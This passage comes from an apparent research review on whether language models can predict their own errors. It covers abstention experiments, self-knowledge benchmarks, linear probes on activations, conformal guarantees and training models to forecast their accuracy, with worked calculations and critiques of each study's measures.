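GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. When its confidence in the first round was 0.1 higher, its chance of abstaining in the second was about 12 percentage points lower, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 0.77. The researchers also measured each question's difficulty by running GPT-4o on it 20 times with the options in different orders. Difficulty added little to confidence as a predictor of abstention, which counts against the idea that GPT-4o abstains only because a question is hard. Three other models gave similar results, but the researchers left out a Llama model that abstained on only 4% of the questions.

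The intervention used Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are open to inspection. The researchers selected 25 questions on which it strongly favored answering over abstaining and 25 on which it favored answering only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. The researchers averaged each group's activations just before the answer and subtracted one average from the other. On 500 new questions, they added this difference to the activations to raise confidence or subtracted it to lower confidence.

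Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of the questions. At the strongest settings, it abstained on 66.5% when the researchers lowered its confidence and on 7.0% when they raised it. They attributed about two-thirds of the effect to probability moving between the real options and the option to abstain, and about a quarter to a change in how confidence translated into abstention.

This is good evidence that something in the activations controls whether Gemma abstains, but weaker evidence that it is a forecast of being right. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the best answer's probability with the probability of abstaining, so their intervention probably included a direct push towards or away from the fifth option. That option also competed with the answers, as in the original Delegate Game.

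The additional abstentions were not well targeted at errors either. When the researchers moved from the strongest high-confidence setting to the strongest low-confidence one, the share of questions that Gemma answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. For every 100 questions, it gave up about 30 correct answers to avoid about 29 wrong ones, which is close to what abstaining at random would have achieved. Gemma's confidence was a poor predictor of whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.62, so making the model rely on it more could not help much.

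In another experiment, the researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it often abstained when it should have answered. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Operators can't assume that a model told to abstain below 70% confidence will do so.

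### What happens when models know their own scores

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models from eight developers in about 250,000 trials. Wang collected 5,000 questions from eight domains, such as arithmetic and social reasoning, and put them to the models in five ways. A model could bet between one and ten points on its answer, skip the question, choose between an easy question and a hard one, or call on a tool or an expert. In the fifth version, it answered freely, and Wang looked for signs of doubt such as hedging.

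Some of these choices imply a precise forecast. In the version with skipping, a correct answer earned three points, a wrong answer lost one, and skipping earned one. A model with probability p of being right should skip when 3p − (1 − p) is less than 1, or when p is below 50%.

If a model used one forecast for all five kinds of behaviour, each kind would show roughly the same questions to be hard for it. Wang reports that the average rank correlation between them was 0.36 for DeepSeek's R1, but below 0.1 for five of the eight models, including two for which it was slightly negative. A model that skips a question may bet heavily on the same question in another conversation, so it is risky to infer from any single kind of choice what a model can foresee.

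Wang also asked models to forecast their success on tasks that combined two domains. His compositional calibration error measures how much worse these forecasts are than forecasts for one domain. For each task it is

|forecast − accuracy| for the combined task − |forecast − accuracy| for its main domain alone,

and Wang averages this over all tasks. If a model forecasts 80% in both cases, and its accuracy is 70% in the domain alone but 30% on the combined task, the error is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Across 112 tasks, the models' errors ranged from 0.434 to 0.758. In an earlier run with about 25 tasks, they ranged from 0.500 to 0.943.

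These values probably exaggerate the problem. If a model attempts each combined task only once, its accuracy on that task is either 0 or 1, so even a well-calibrated forecast of 50% will be off by 0.5. But Wang reports that every model's average confidence was above 73% while its accuracy on the combined tasks was below 54%. This fits the suggestion from the programming studies that models don't account for all the ways a longer task can fail.

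In the main experiment, each task had two parts from different domains, and the model could do each part itself, use a tool or defer to someone else. Wang called a domain weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median in the earlier tests. He then measured the confident failure rate, the share of all parts from weak domains that the model did itself and got wrong.

| Condition | Average confident failure rate |
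|---|---|
| No information about its scores | 60.0% |
| Model sees its own scores by domain | 60.5% |
| Model sees its scores and instructions to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

Showing models their scores had no significant effect, and instructions helped somewhat. Wang concludes that models fail to act on what they know about themselves, and that operators should impose external limits. But the experiment doesn't show that a model knew it would fail on a particular task. A model can't tell from its score for a whole domain which questions it will get wrong, and it may ignore that score while still acting on its confidence in each answer, as GPT-4o seemed to do. Wang's main measure of self-knowledge doesn't show this either, because it compares a model's accuracy when betting with its accuracy when answering freely, and neither is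 a forecast.

The fall to 14.3% also results partly from how the failure rate is measured. It counts only failures in weak domains, where the program stopped models from working alone. Of the tasks the program handed off, the model would have got 38.7% right.

Wang's figures for the cost of the program allow a fairer test. Working alone, the models got 37% of all task parts right. The program passed on about half of the parts, and the models' correct answers on the rest amounted to 22% of the total. If the limits didn't change those answers, the program's error recall was about 56% at a false-alarm rate of about 40%. With outside help that was right half the time, overall success rose from 37% to 47%, while passing on the same number of parts at random would have raised it to about 44%. The program did add something, but much of the benefit came simply from asking for help so often. (Some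 of the preprint's figures also disagree. The highest failure rate without help is 93.7% in the text and 100% in the main table.)

### Is "I don't know" a forecast of failure?

Outside these experiments, the most familiar choice of this kind is replying "I don't know". This reply works as a failure flag if the model gives it before any part of an answer, but how often a model declines does not by itself measure error recall.

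AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate based on such replies. With W for the number of wrong answers and A for the number of questions the model declined, and leaving aside partly correct answers, the rate is

hallucination rate = W / (W + A).

One minus this rate is A / (W + A), the share of declined questions among all those the model didn't answer correctly. It looks like error recall because it appears to give the share of potential errors that the model avoided. But it counts every declined question as an error avoided, including those the model would have got right. If A_w is the number of declined questions that it would have got wrong, then

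error recall = A_w / (W + A_w).

Since A_w can't be larger than A, error recall can be at most one minus the hallucination rate. The two are equal only if the model would have failed on every question it declined. A model that declines every question gets a perfect hallucination rate of zero, regardless of how many it could have answered correctly.

Researchers can find A_w only by getting forced answers to the declined questions. Kumaran and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, because the model answered all 1,000 questions before it had the option to abstain. It got 637 right. With the option, it answered 300 correctly and 134 incorrectly, and abstained on 566. If the questions it still answered had the same outcome in both rounds, the full table is:

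| | Would be wrong | Would be correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 229 | 337 | 566 |
| Answered | 134 | 300 | 434 |
| Total | 363 | 637 | 1,000 |

GPT-4o's error recall was about 63%, lower than the 81% one might infer from its hallucination rate of 134 / 700 ≈ 19%. Its false-alarm rate was about 53%. It would have been wrong on only 40% of the questions where it abstained, barely more than the 36% of all questions that it got wrong. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o's preferred answer changed between rounds on 18% of the questions.

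GPT-4o's answer probabilities were a much better warning of errors than its decisions to abstain. On a separate set of similar questions, the probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence follows normal distributions, flagging the answers with the lowest probabilities would catch well over 90% of errors at the same false-alarm rate as abstaining.

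## Can a coming error be read from the model's internal state?

GPT-4o's answer probabilities predicted its errors better than its decisions to abstain did, so a model can contain a better signal of a coming error than the one it acts on. Researchers use probes to look for such a signal earlier in the computation, in the model's activations. Building a probe requires recording these activations, so the evidence here comes from openly released models, none with more than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

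### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations. Building one takes five steps:

1. Show the model a question and record one layer's activations at the last token of the question.
2. Let the model answer, and label the question "correct" or "wrong" by the outcome.
3. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of questions.
4. Choose a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum tends to be high before correct answers and low before wrong ones.
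5. Compute the sum for new questions and measure how well it ranks future successes above future failures, usually by AUROC.

Researchers use the last token because the activations at each token reflect only the text up to that point. They leave the model's own weights unchanged. (Training a probe together with the model's weights is a different method, because it can change what the activations contain.)

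The simplest way to choose the weights is to compare averages, as Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) do in *No Answer Needed*. Let h be the list of activations for one question, μ_true the average list for questions the model answered correctly, and μ_false the average for those it got wrong. Then

w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score shows how far a question lies from the midpoint, towards the successes if it is positive and towards the failures if it is negative.

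Suppose a layer had only two activations. (A real one has thousands.) Two questions that the model answered correctly gave (6, 2) and (4, 4), and two that it got wrong gave (2, 1) and (0, −1). The averages are (5, 3) and (1, 0), so w = (4, 3), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (3, 1.5). If the question about the capital of Australia gives (2, 1), its score is

[(2 − 3) × 4 + (1 − 1.5) × 3] / 5 = −1.1.

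With a cut-off at zero, the probe flags the question as a likely failure before the model has produced a word of its answer.

Another common method, logistic regression, converts the sum to a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. For either method, step 5 has to use new questions, because with 4,000 activations per question, some set of weights will almost always separate 1,000 training questions perfectly, even if the labels are random.

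### From trivia to cities, medals and sums

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built probes for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They trained the probes on questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions. They asked open questions, which are hard to answer correctly by guessing, and set the temperature to zero.

They first used 10,000 of these questions to find the best layer for each model. Early layers predicted success poorly, and prediction levelled off around the middle layers. The best layer was 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, 44 of 64 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

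The researchers applied the trivia probes to five other sets of questions without refitting them. Three sets covered which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. The other two contained simple sums, such as 5 plus 2, and school word problems from GSM8K. For comparison, the researchers asked each model to state its confidence, and they trained a text-only predictor without using the model's activations. This predictor applied logistic regression to 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model produced from each question. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

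| Test questions | Probe | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence | Error recall implied for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 | 35–52% |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 | 27–52% |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 | 34–65% |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 | 43–59% |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 | 16–41% |
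| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 10–18% |

The last column is calculated from the probe's AUROC and is not a result from the study. It gives error recall at a false-alarm rate of 10%, assuming the probe's scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory. Random guessing would give a recall of 10%.

The probes did much better than stated confidence in most cases. For Mistral 7B on trivia, the AUROC was 0.80 for the probe and 0.57 for stated confidence. But for Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence did better than the probe on two of the sets, simple sums (0.91 against 0.84) and GSM8K (0.60 against 0.50).

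On GSM8K the trivia probes were close to useless. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that success at recalling facts and success at arithmetic may correspond to different directions in the activations. But the same probes worked well on simple sums, so the presence of numbers alone can't explain the failure. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the activations at the end of the question may not yet reflect whether the model will make a mistake in the third step. They do contain some information about coming errors that the trivia probes don't detect, because probes trained on GSM8K itself classified about two-thirds of its questions correctly.

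Ranking questions well isn't enough to issue failure flags, which also require a cut-off. The researchers report how accurately the probes sorted questions into future successes and failures, with a cut-off set on the training questions. For the trivia probes on GSM8K, this accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.3% for all six models, though the models' own success rates ranged from 11% to 44%. That would be a strange coincidence unless errors and correct answers counted equally. If they did, then, with r for error recall and f for the false-alarm rate,

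accuracy = ½[r + (1 − f)], so r − f = 2 × accuracy − 1.

On new trivia questions the accuracy was 67% to 75%, so error recall exceeded the false-alarm rate by 34 to 50 percentage points. On the city questions, Ministral 8B's trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.84 but an accuracy of 50.0%. It ranked the questions well, but its cut-off was so far off that it must have flagged nearly all of them or nearly none. A probe trained on the city questions, with its own cut-off, reached 77% accuracy. An operator who moves a probe to a new kind of question therefore needs some labelled answers of that kind to reset the cut-off. The operator may not need many, since 160 trivia questions were enough to train a reasonably good probe, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of about 48,500.

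### Does the probe read the topic?

A probe could predict errors without any information about the model's own abilities. If a model is weak on medieval history and strong on films, a probe that detects only the subject of a question can predict many of the model's failures.

This explanation is hard to reject for trivia. The text-only predictor, which needs only the wording of the questions and a record of the model's past results, beat the probe for five of the six models. A more flexible version that combines many decision trees beat it for all six.

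The transfer results are better evidence that the activations add something. The trivia probe beat the text-only predictor on cities and birth years for all six models, by 6 to 22 points of AUROC, and on medals for five of the six. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as proof that the activations contain a signal about competence that the text lacks. But the two methods also differ in how closely they can fit the training questions. The decision trees fitted trivia better than logistic regression did, but transferred worse to cities, birth years, medals and GSM8K for all six models. A probe made from two averages is simpler still, and may transfer well partly for that reason. Applying the same two-average method to the text-only numbers would separate the effect of the simpler method from that of the activations.

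The probe may also be measuring how famous the subject of a question is. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Famous names appear more often in training data, and models are more likely to answer questions about them correctly. A probe that measures familiarity would therefore transfer across questions about cities, people and books. People's early feeling of knowing similarly depends on how familiar the words of a question are. Such a probe would still give useful warnings, but it would miss errors about familiar things. For example, Mistral put the author A. A. Milne's birth year ten years too late, and this answer had one of the highest scores among its wrong answers.

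Some models replied "I don't know", which the researchers counted as an error. These replies had some of the lowest scores, below those of ordinary wrong answers. Where they were common, the probe succeeded partly by predicting that the model would decline to answer, so its recall on errors that would mislead a user must have been lower than its overall recall.

### Mathematics and longer reasoning

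Probes trained on trivia questions fail on word problems, but probes trained on mathematics can do well on them. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to predict models' success on mathematics and programming tasks. They recorded activations before each answer, at the markers that follow the question and open the model's turn. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, can reason at low, medium or high effort before it answers. It attempted each problem five times, and they scored its most frequent answer.

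The researchers report that the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model solved more problems. They conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the question. The separate results give a more mixed picture:

| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
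| AMC, a school competition | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME, a harder competition | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The average covers MATH, GSM8K and AIME. Most of its fall comes from AIME, where the model at high effort got only one or two of the 30 problems wrong, so the 0.375 depends on how one or two errors were ranked. MATH showed no decline. The AMC results are the best evidence that a decline can occur, because the test is large and the model still made hundreds of errors at high effort. A more flexible, non-linear probe seemed to recover much of the loss, averaging 0.76 at high effort, but that average also depended on AIME.

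Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with two simple predictors, the length of the question and the words it contains. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at temperature zero, the average AUROC was 0.84 for the probe, 0.64 for the words and 0.61 for length. On MATH alone, the words did much better, reaching 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, against 0.86 for the probe. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, these scores correspond to an error recall of 43% for the words and 59% for the probe at a false-alarm rate of 10%, so word counts alone catch about three-quarters as many errors as the probe. On programming tasks, where success meant solving a problem at least once in five attempts, the words did slightly better than the probe for a DeepSeek model, at 0.83 against 0.81.

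The AMC problems also allow a test of whether the probe reads general difficulty, because thousands of students have taken them and their results give each problem a difficulty score. The researchers trained some probes to predict that score and others to predict the model's own success rate. The rank correlation on new problems was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success. The activations therefore give a better picture of what students find hard than of what the model will get wrong. (Part of the gap may be noise, since five attempts give only a rough success rate.)

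Even so, the probes for the model's success measured more than human difficulty. At every level of effort, they predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' scores did, and the correlation between their predictions and those scores fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as effort increased. The probes could still be measuring what is hard for language models in general.

Probes transferred unevenly even within mathematics. For GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for one trained on MATH. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on GSM8K instead of MATH lowered the AUROC by only five points.

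### Sending each question to the cheapest adequate model

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts are good enough to act on. They gave a program five options, which were two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of effort. For each question it chose the option with the highest value of

p − λc,

where p is the probe's estimate of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has an 80% chance and a cost of 0.05, and an expensive one has a 95% chance and a cost of 1. With λ = 0.2 the cheap model wins by 0.79 to 0.75. With λ = 0.1 the expensive one wins by 0.85 to 0.795.

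On MATH, the program matched the 92% accuracy of always using high effort at about 30% of the cost, $12.56 instead of $40.00 for the whole test. The saving is much smaller compared with always using medium effort, which reached 91.4% for $11.78. The program's closest setting reached 91.7% for $10.35, a saving of 12%. A program that correctly predicted every success and failure would have reached 95.7% for $6.37, so better forecasts could both raise accuracy and lower the cost.

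The gain was larger on 30 AIME problems from 2025. The program answered 28 correctly, as many as high effort did, and cost 37% less. Medium effort alone got 25 right. But this result came from the best of several settings of λ, and an operator would have to choose a setting before knowing the results.

### Warnings with a limit on their error

A probe can predict more about a reply than whether it is correct. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had Llama 3.1 8B explain its reasoning and then give an answer. Their probe predicted that answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. On 27 sets of classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, they skipped the explanation whenever the probe was confident and used its prediction instead. This cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Other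 probes predicted whether the model would decline a question, break a required output format, or give a low-confidence answer. A later version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference, reports that an early-warning system of this kind reduced jailbreaking by 91% (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training).

To limit false warnings, Ashok and May use ideas from conformal prediction, a method for turning a classifier's confidence into a guarantee. Suppose a researcher sets aside 99 labelled questions not used in training and wants to limit errors to 10%.

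1. For each question, compute one minus the probability that the probe gave to what actually happened. A high value means that the probe did badly.
2. Sort the 99 values and take the one at rank (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.35.
3. For a new question, accept every outcome to which the probe gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.35 = 65%.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, its value is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore at least 90%, and so

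P(the actual outcome is among those accepted) ≥ 90%.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the questions is equally likely. If users start asking a different kind of question, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

Ashok and May use a slightly different rule in their experiments. They find the lowest confidence at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on the set-aside questions were right, and let the probe make no prediction below that level. The guarantee above concerns all questions, not just those on which the probe makes a prediction, so it doesn't directly cover this rule. A cut-off that barely reaches 90% on one sample can fall short on the next. In the tests of whether the model would keep to a required data format, the probe's accuracy was as low as 84% on one set.

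Even if the guarantee held perfectly, it would limit how often the probe is wrong, which is closer to error precision than to error recall. The probes made a prediction about whether the model would decline for 83% of requests in a mix of harmless and malicious ones, but for only about 15% of questions in one set that mixed answerable and unanswerable ones. Probes for low-confidence answers typically made a prediction for around 4% of cases. In one of these tests, half the cases were low-confidence answers, so a probe that made predictions for 4% of cases could have flagged at most 8% of the low-confidence answers.

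Topic is a strong alternative explanation for these results. A classifier that had learned to recognise malicious requests would predict most refusals, and one that could recognise favourable reviews would predict most of a competent model's answers about them. The probe may have been doing the task itself, since accuracy rose on several datasets when its prediction replaced the model's explanation and answer.

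Ashok and May also tried to predict whether the model would choose a wrong option on multiple-choice questions, and the results were close to random. They suggest that a probe can't detect an error if recognising it takes knowledge the model lacks. The trivia probes did succeed, but multiple-choice outcomes are harder to predict because the model can guess correctly by luck, and written reasoning adds further uncertainty between the question and the answer. Still, the result suggests that a probe may be good at predicting what a model will say but poor at predicting whether it will be right.

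### Surprise at the question's own words

Some commercial services don't reveal activations but do report probabilities. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, use only the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of the question as it processes them. Their main measure is surprisal:

surprisal(token) = −log₂ P(token | the text before it).

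A token's surprisal rises as its probability falls, from 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 to 10 bits at 1/1,024. The other two measures are how widely the model's probability is spread over possible tokens at each point and how much each token helps to predict the next. A small classifier learns to predict errors from the average and highest value of each measure across the sentence.

The tests used five sets of sentences with idioms, metaphors and similar expressions, and models had to decide whether a phrase was literal or figurative. Simpler measures, such as the average probability of the whole sentence, often caught no errors (an F1 of zero) for larger models on the hardest sets. The new measures raised F1 on every set and for every family of models, most visibly for the smallest models.

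Small models also make more errors, and F1 rises with the error rate even if the predictor learns nothing. Flagging every question gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the answers are wrong and 0.18 when a tenth are. A weak model may also favor one answer. If it calls nearly every phrase figurative, nearly all its errors will be on literal sentences, and a classifier can predict them by learning to recognize literal sentences. Ruling this out would require measuring error recall separately for literal and figurative sentences.

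### A signal the model may not use

A successful probe shows that a researcher who knows which answers were wrong can train a classifier to predict errors from the model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses this information or can report it. The activations also contain the question's length and language, and a probe could find those whether or not they affect the answer.

Mistral 7B illustrates the difference, since the probe separated right from wrong trivia answers far better than the model's stated confidence did. But the model's "I don't know" replies came with some of the lowest probe scores, which suggests that whatever the probe measures may also influence the decision to decline. Because this is only a correlation, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes to establish that the model uses it. Kumaran and colleagues did this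 with Gemma, but the signal they changed reflected Gemma's preference for answering, not whether its answers were right.

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tested whether a signal of this kind can help a model correct itself. A student model works on a mathematics problem, stops partway, and writes a question about its solution for a teacher model, usually a copy of itself. Before the teacher replies, a small non-linear probe compares the student's activations before and after the question and estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct. This estimate is not a pre-answer forecast, because the student has already begun its solution.

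The probe's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.121 for the largest. These scores are hard to judge without each model's success rate on the same problems. For example, if a model is right 85% of the time, a forecast of 85% on every problem would score 0.128.

In the more selective version of the experiment, a second program first picked out weak steps. The student then wrote several possible questions. If the probe put the chance of success at 60% or less for any of them, the teacher answered the most promising one and the student rewrote the step. This happened in 539 of 3,839 cases. The student's usual answer had been wrong in 277 of these (51%), so the warnings were far from random, though this was partly due to the second program's selection of weak steps.

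The rewriting hardly helped. Multiplied by the number of cases, the reported changes in accuracy come to about 21 more correct answers where the student had usually been wrong and about 19 fewer where it had usually been right. Accuracy fell most, by 13.8 points, on the 135 problems that the student had solved in all five earlier attempts. Luo and colleagues suggest that a question about a step implies doubt, which the student treats as a reason to change its answer. A stronger teacher didn't reliably fix this. When the largest Qwen3 model taught the smallest at fixed intervals, the student did worse than when it had taught itself.

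## What do models learn when trained to forecast their own errors?

A linear probe can use only the information that a model's activations already contain. Researchers can also train the model to forecast, changing its weights so that its activations carry a better signal. This usually raises the scores, but it doesn't always raise error recall. A model can improve its forecasts by learning which questions it gets wrong, how much its answers vary, or just its average success rate.

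### P(IK), the probability that "I know"

In an early attempt, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training set 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They added a value head, a small extra output that turns the activations at the last token of the question into a probability, and trained it together with the whole model to predict the labels.

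These mixed labels teach the model its success rate. If it forecasts p, its total penalty for this question is

penalty = −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 20/30. The target is therefore the same quantity as the 0.6 for the weak model and the capital of Australia. It also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. The researchers credit Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, where picking at random succeeds about three times in four.

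The researchers trained one 52-billion-parameter forecaster on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, short Python programs and LAMBADA, a test of filling in the last word of a passage. They tested both on these four tasks and on school word problems from GSM8K, which neither was trained on. Each cell gives the result for the trivia-only forecaster, then for the one trained on four tasks.

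| Test questions | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) | Implied error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.873 | 0.151 / 0.145 | 61% / 63% |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.987 | 0.194 / 0.042 | 78% / 97% |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 / 0.853 | 0.431 / 0.108 | 18% / 58% |
| Python programs | 0.687 / 0.881 | 0.164 / 0.109 | 28% / 65% |
| GSM8K | 0.624 / 0.752 | 0.200 / 0.121 | 20% / 37% |

The last column is a calculation from AUROC, not a result from the study. It assumes the bell curves of signal detection theory and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A question counts as an error if at least half of the model's sampled answers to it were wrong.

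Discrimination partly carried over from trivia to new tasks, but calibration often did not. The trivia-only forecaster ranked arithmetic questions better than trivia questions, yet its Brier score was worse because its probabilities were wrong. On LAMBADA it gave nearly every question a low P(IK), and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. An operator who flagged LAMBADA questions with a P(IK) below 50% would get high error recall, but only because almost every question would be flagged.

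The forecaster trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident on new tasks. The forecaster trained on four tasks was instead overconfident on GSM8K. An operator therefore can't correct forecasts on a new task by always shifting them in the same direction.

The forecasts depended on more than a question's topic. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the model had trained only on bare questions. Good hints also raised P(IK) on word problems, and misleading hints raised it too, but by less.

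Kadavath and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no training, the variety in a model's answers to the same question. They suspected that a model makes up a different answer each time when it doesn't know the right one. They sampled 200 answers per question, and the answers to trivia questions did vary more when the model was wrong. On programming tasks, this signal became less useful as models grew, because the larger ones wrote many different programs that were all correct.

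### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues studied what this kind of training teaches, using ten open models, most with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and five sets of multiple-choice questions. Two sets came from MMLU-Pro, one with four options per question and one with ten. A third came from MedMCQA, which contains medical questions with four options. The researchers generated the other two sets, which contained sums, one with four options and one with ten.

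The models had to choose an option without writing out any reasoning first. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it assigns to the right option, while output consistency measures only how concentrated its probabilities are.

The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data. Forecasters trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease. The researchers chose test topics that the models answered about as accurately as the training topics, which reduced the risk of mistaking a change in question difficulty for a change in forecasting ability. The arithmetic sets were less varied. The test questions were multiplications by a single digit, while training covered harder multiplications and both easy and hard additions and subtractions.

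For each set, Yax and colleagues trained a copy of the model together with a linear probe at its last layer. Training minimised the squared difference between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy. The trained copy could no longer answer questions, so using this method would require the original for answers and the copy for forecasts.

Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the correlation for the probes was 0.73, and it rose for every model on every set. But the two figures differ in format as well as training, because the first comes from words and the second from activations. The five-token limit on stated forecasts and the plain-text prompts, which left out the chat models' usual conversation format, may also have lowered the first figure.

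The researchers point out that an untrained probe would produce arbitrary numbers, so it couldn't serve as a baseline. They could instead have trained a probe and kept the model's weights fixed, as the studies of trivia questions did. That would have shown how much of the improvement required changing the model.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

The researchers trained every forecaster to predict accuracy, but many of the forecasts followed output consistency more closely. On unseen medical topics, the forecasts for Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. They were about right when the model consistently chose the correct option, but much too high when it consistently chose a wrong one. On arithmetic, the forecasts followed accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency.

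The averages across all ten models show the same pattern. In this table, a positive number means that forecasts followed accuracy more closely than consistency, and a negative number means the opposite.

| Training questions | Test questions | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Academic or medical | Unseen topics from the same set | −0.12 |
| Academic or medical | All five sets | −0.13 |
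| Arithmetic | Unseen arithmetic from the same set | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical | −0.14 |

Forecasters trained on medical questions didn't follow accuracy on sums, so arithmetic itself probably doesn't make accuracy easy to forecast. Yax and colleagues suggest that the similarity between training and test questions matters instead. They used a separate model, which represents text as lists of numbers, to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the more the forecasts tended to follow consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

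The order of learning supports this explanation. On academic and medical questions, the forecasts began to follow consistency early in training. Later, they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the unseen topics they still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. In the later stage, the model therefore seems to have been largely memorising its results on particular questions.

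The researchers tested whether the probe's position had produced the link with consistency, since activations at the last layer directly determine the probabilities of the options. When they repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network, the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On academic and medical questions, the forecasts still followed consistency more closely than accuracy, by 0.13. On arithmetic, the advantage of accuracy over consistency fell from 0.27 to 0.02. The link with consistency is therefore not just a side effect of reading the last layer.

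These findings may also help explain why P(IK) could rank questions well on a new task while giving the wrong probabilities. Suppose that when a model answers consistently, it is right 80% of the time on trivia but 95% of the time on arithmetic. A forecaster that learned the 80% figure from trivia would still rank consistent answers above inconsistent ones in arithmetic, but its probabilities would be too low. Nobody has tested this explanation on the models Kadavath and colleagues used.

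### Why confident errors escape

Suppose a model chooses among four options for the capital of Australia. It picks Sydney 95% of the time and divides the other 5% equally among Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. Its output consistency is

1 − 0.253 / 1.386 ≈ 0.82,

where 0.253 is the entropy of these probabilities and 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. On another question, the model picks the right option 95% of the time and divides the rest in the same way. Its consistency is again 0.82, but its accuracy is 95% on the second question and only 1.7% on the first. A forecaster that relies on consistency alone must give both questions the same forecast.

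Training on squared error also determines what that forecast will be. Suppose the model's favourite option is right on 80% of the questions with this pattern of probabilities. Its average accuracy on them is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 1.7% ≈ 76%.

A forecast of 76% gives the lowest average squared error and is perfectly calibrated across the group, but it is about 75 points too high for the question about the capital of Australia.

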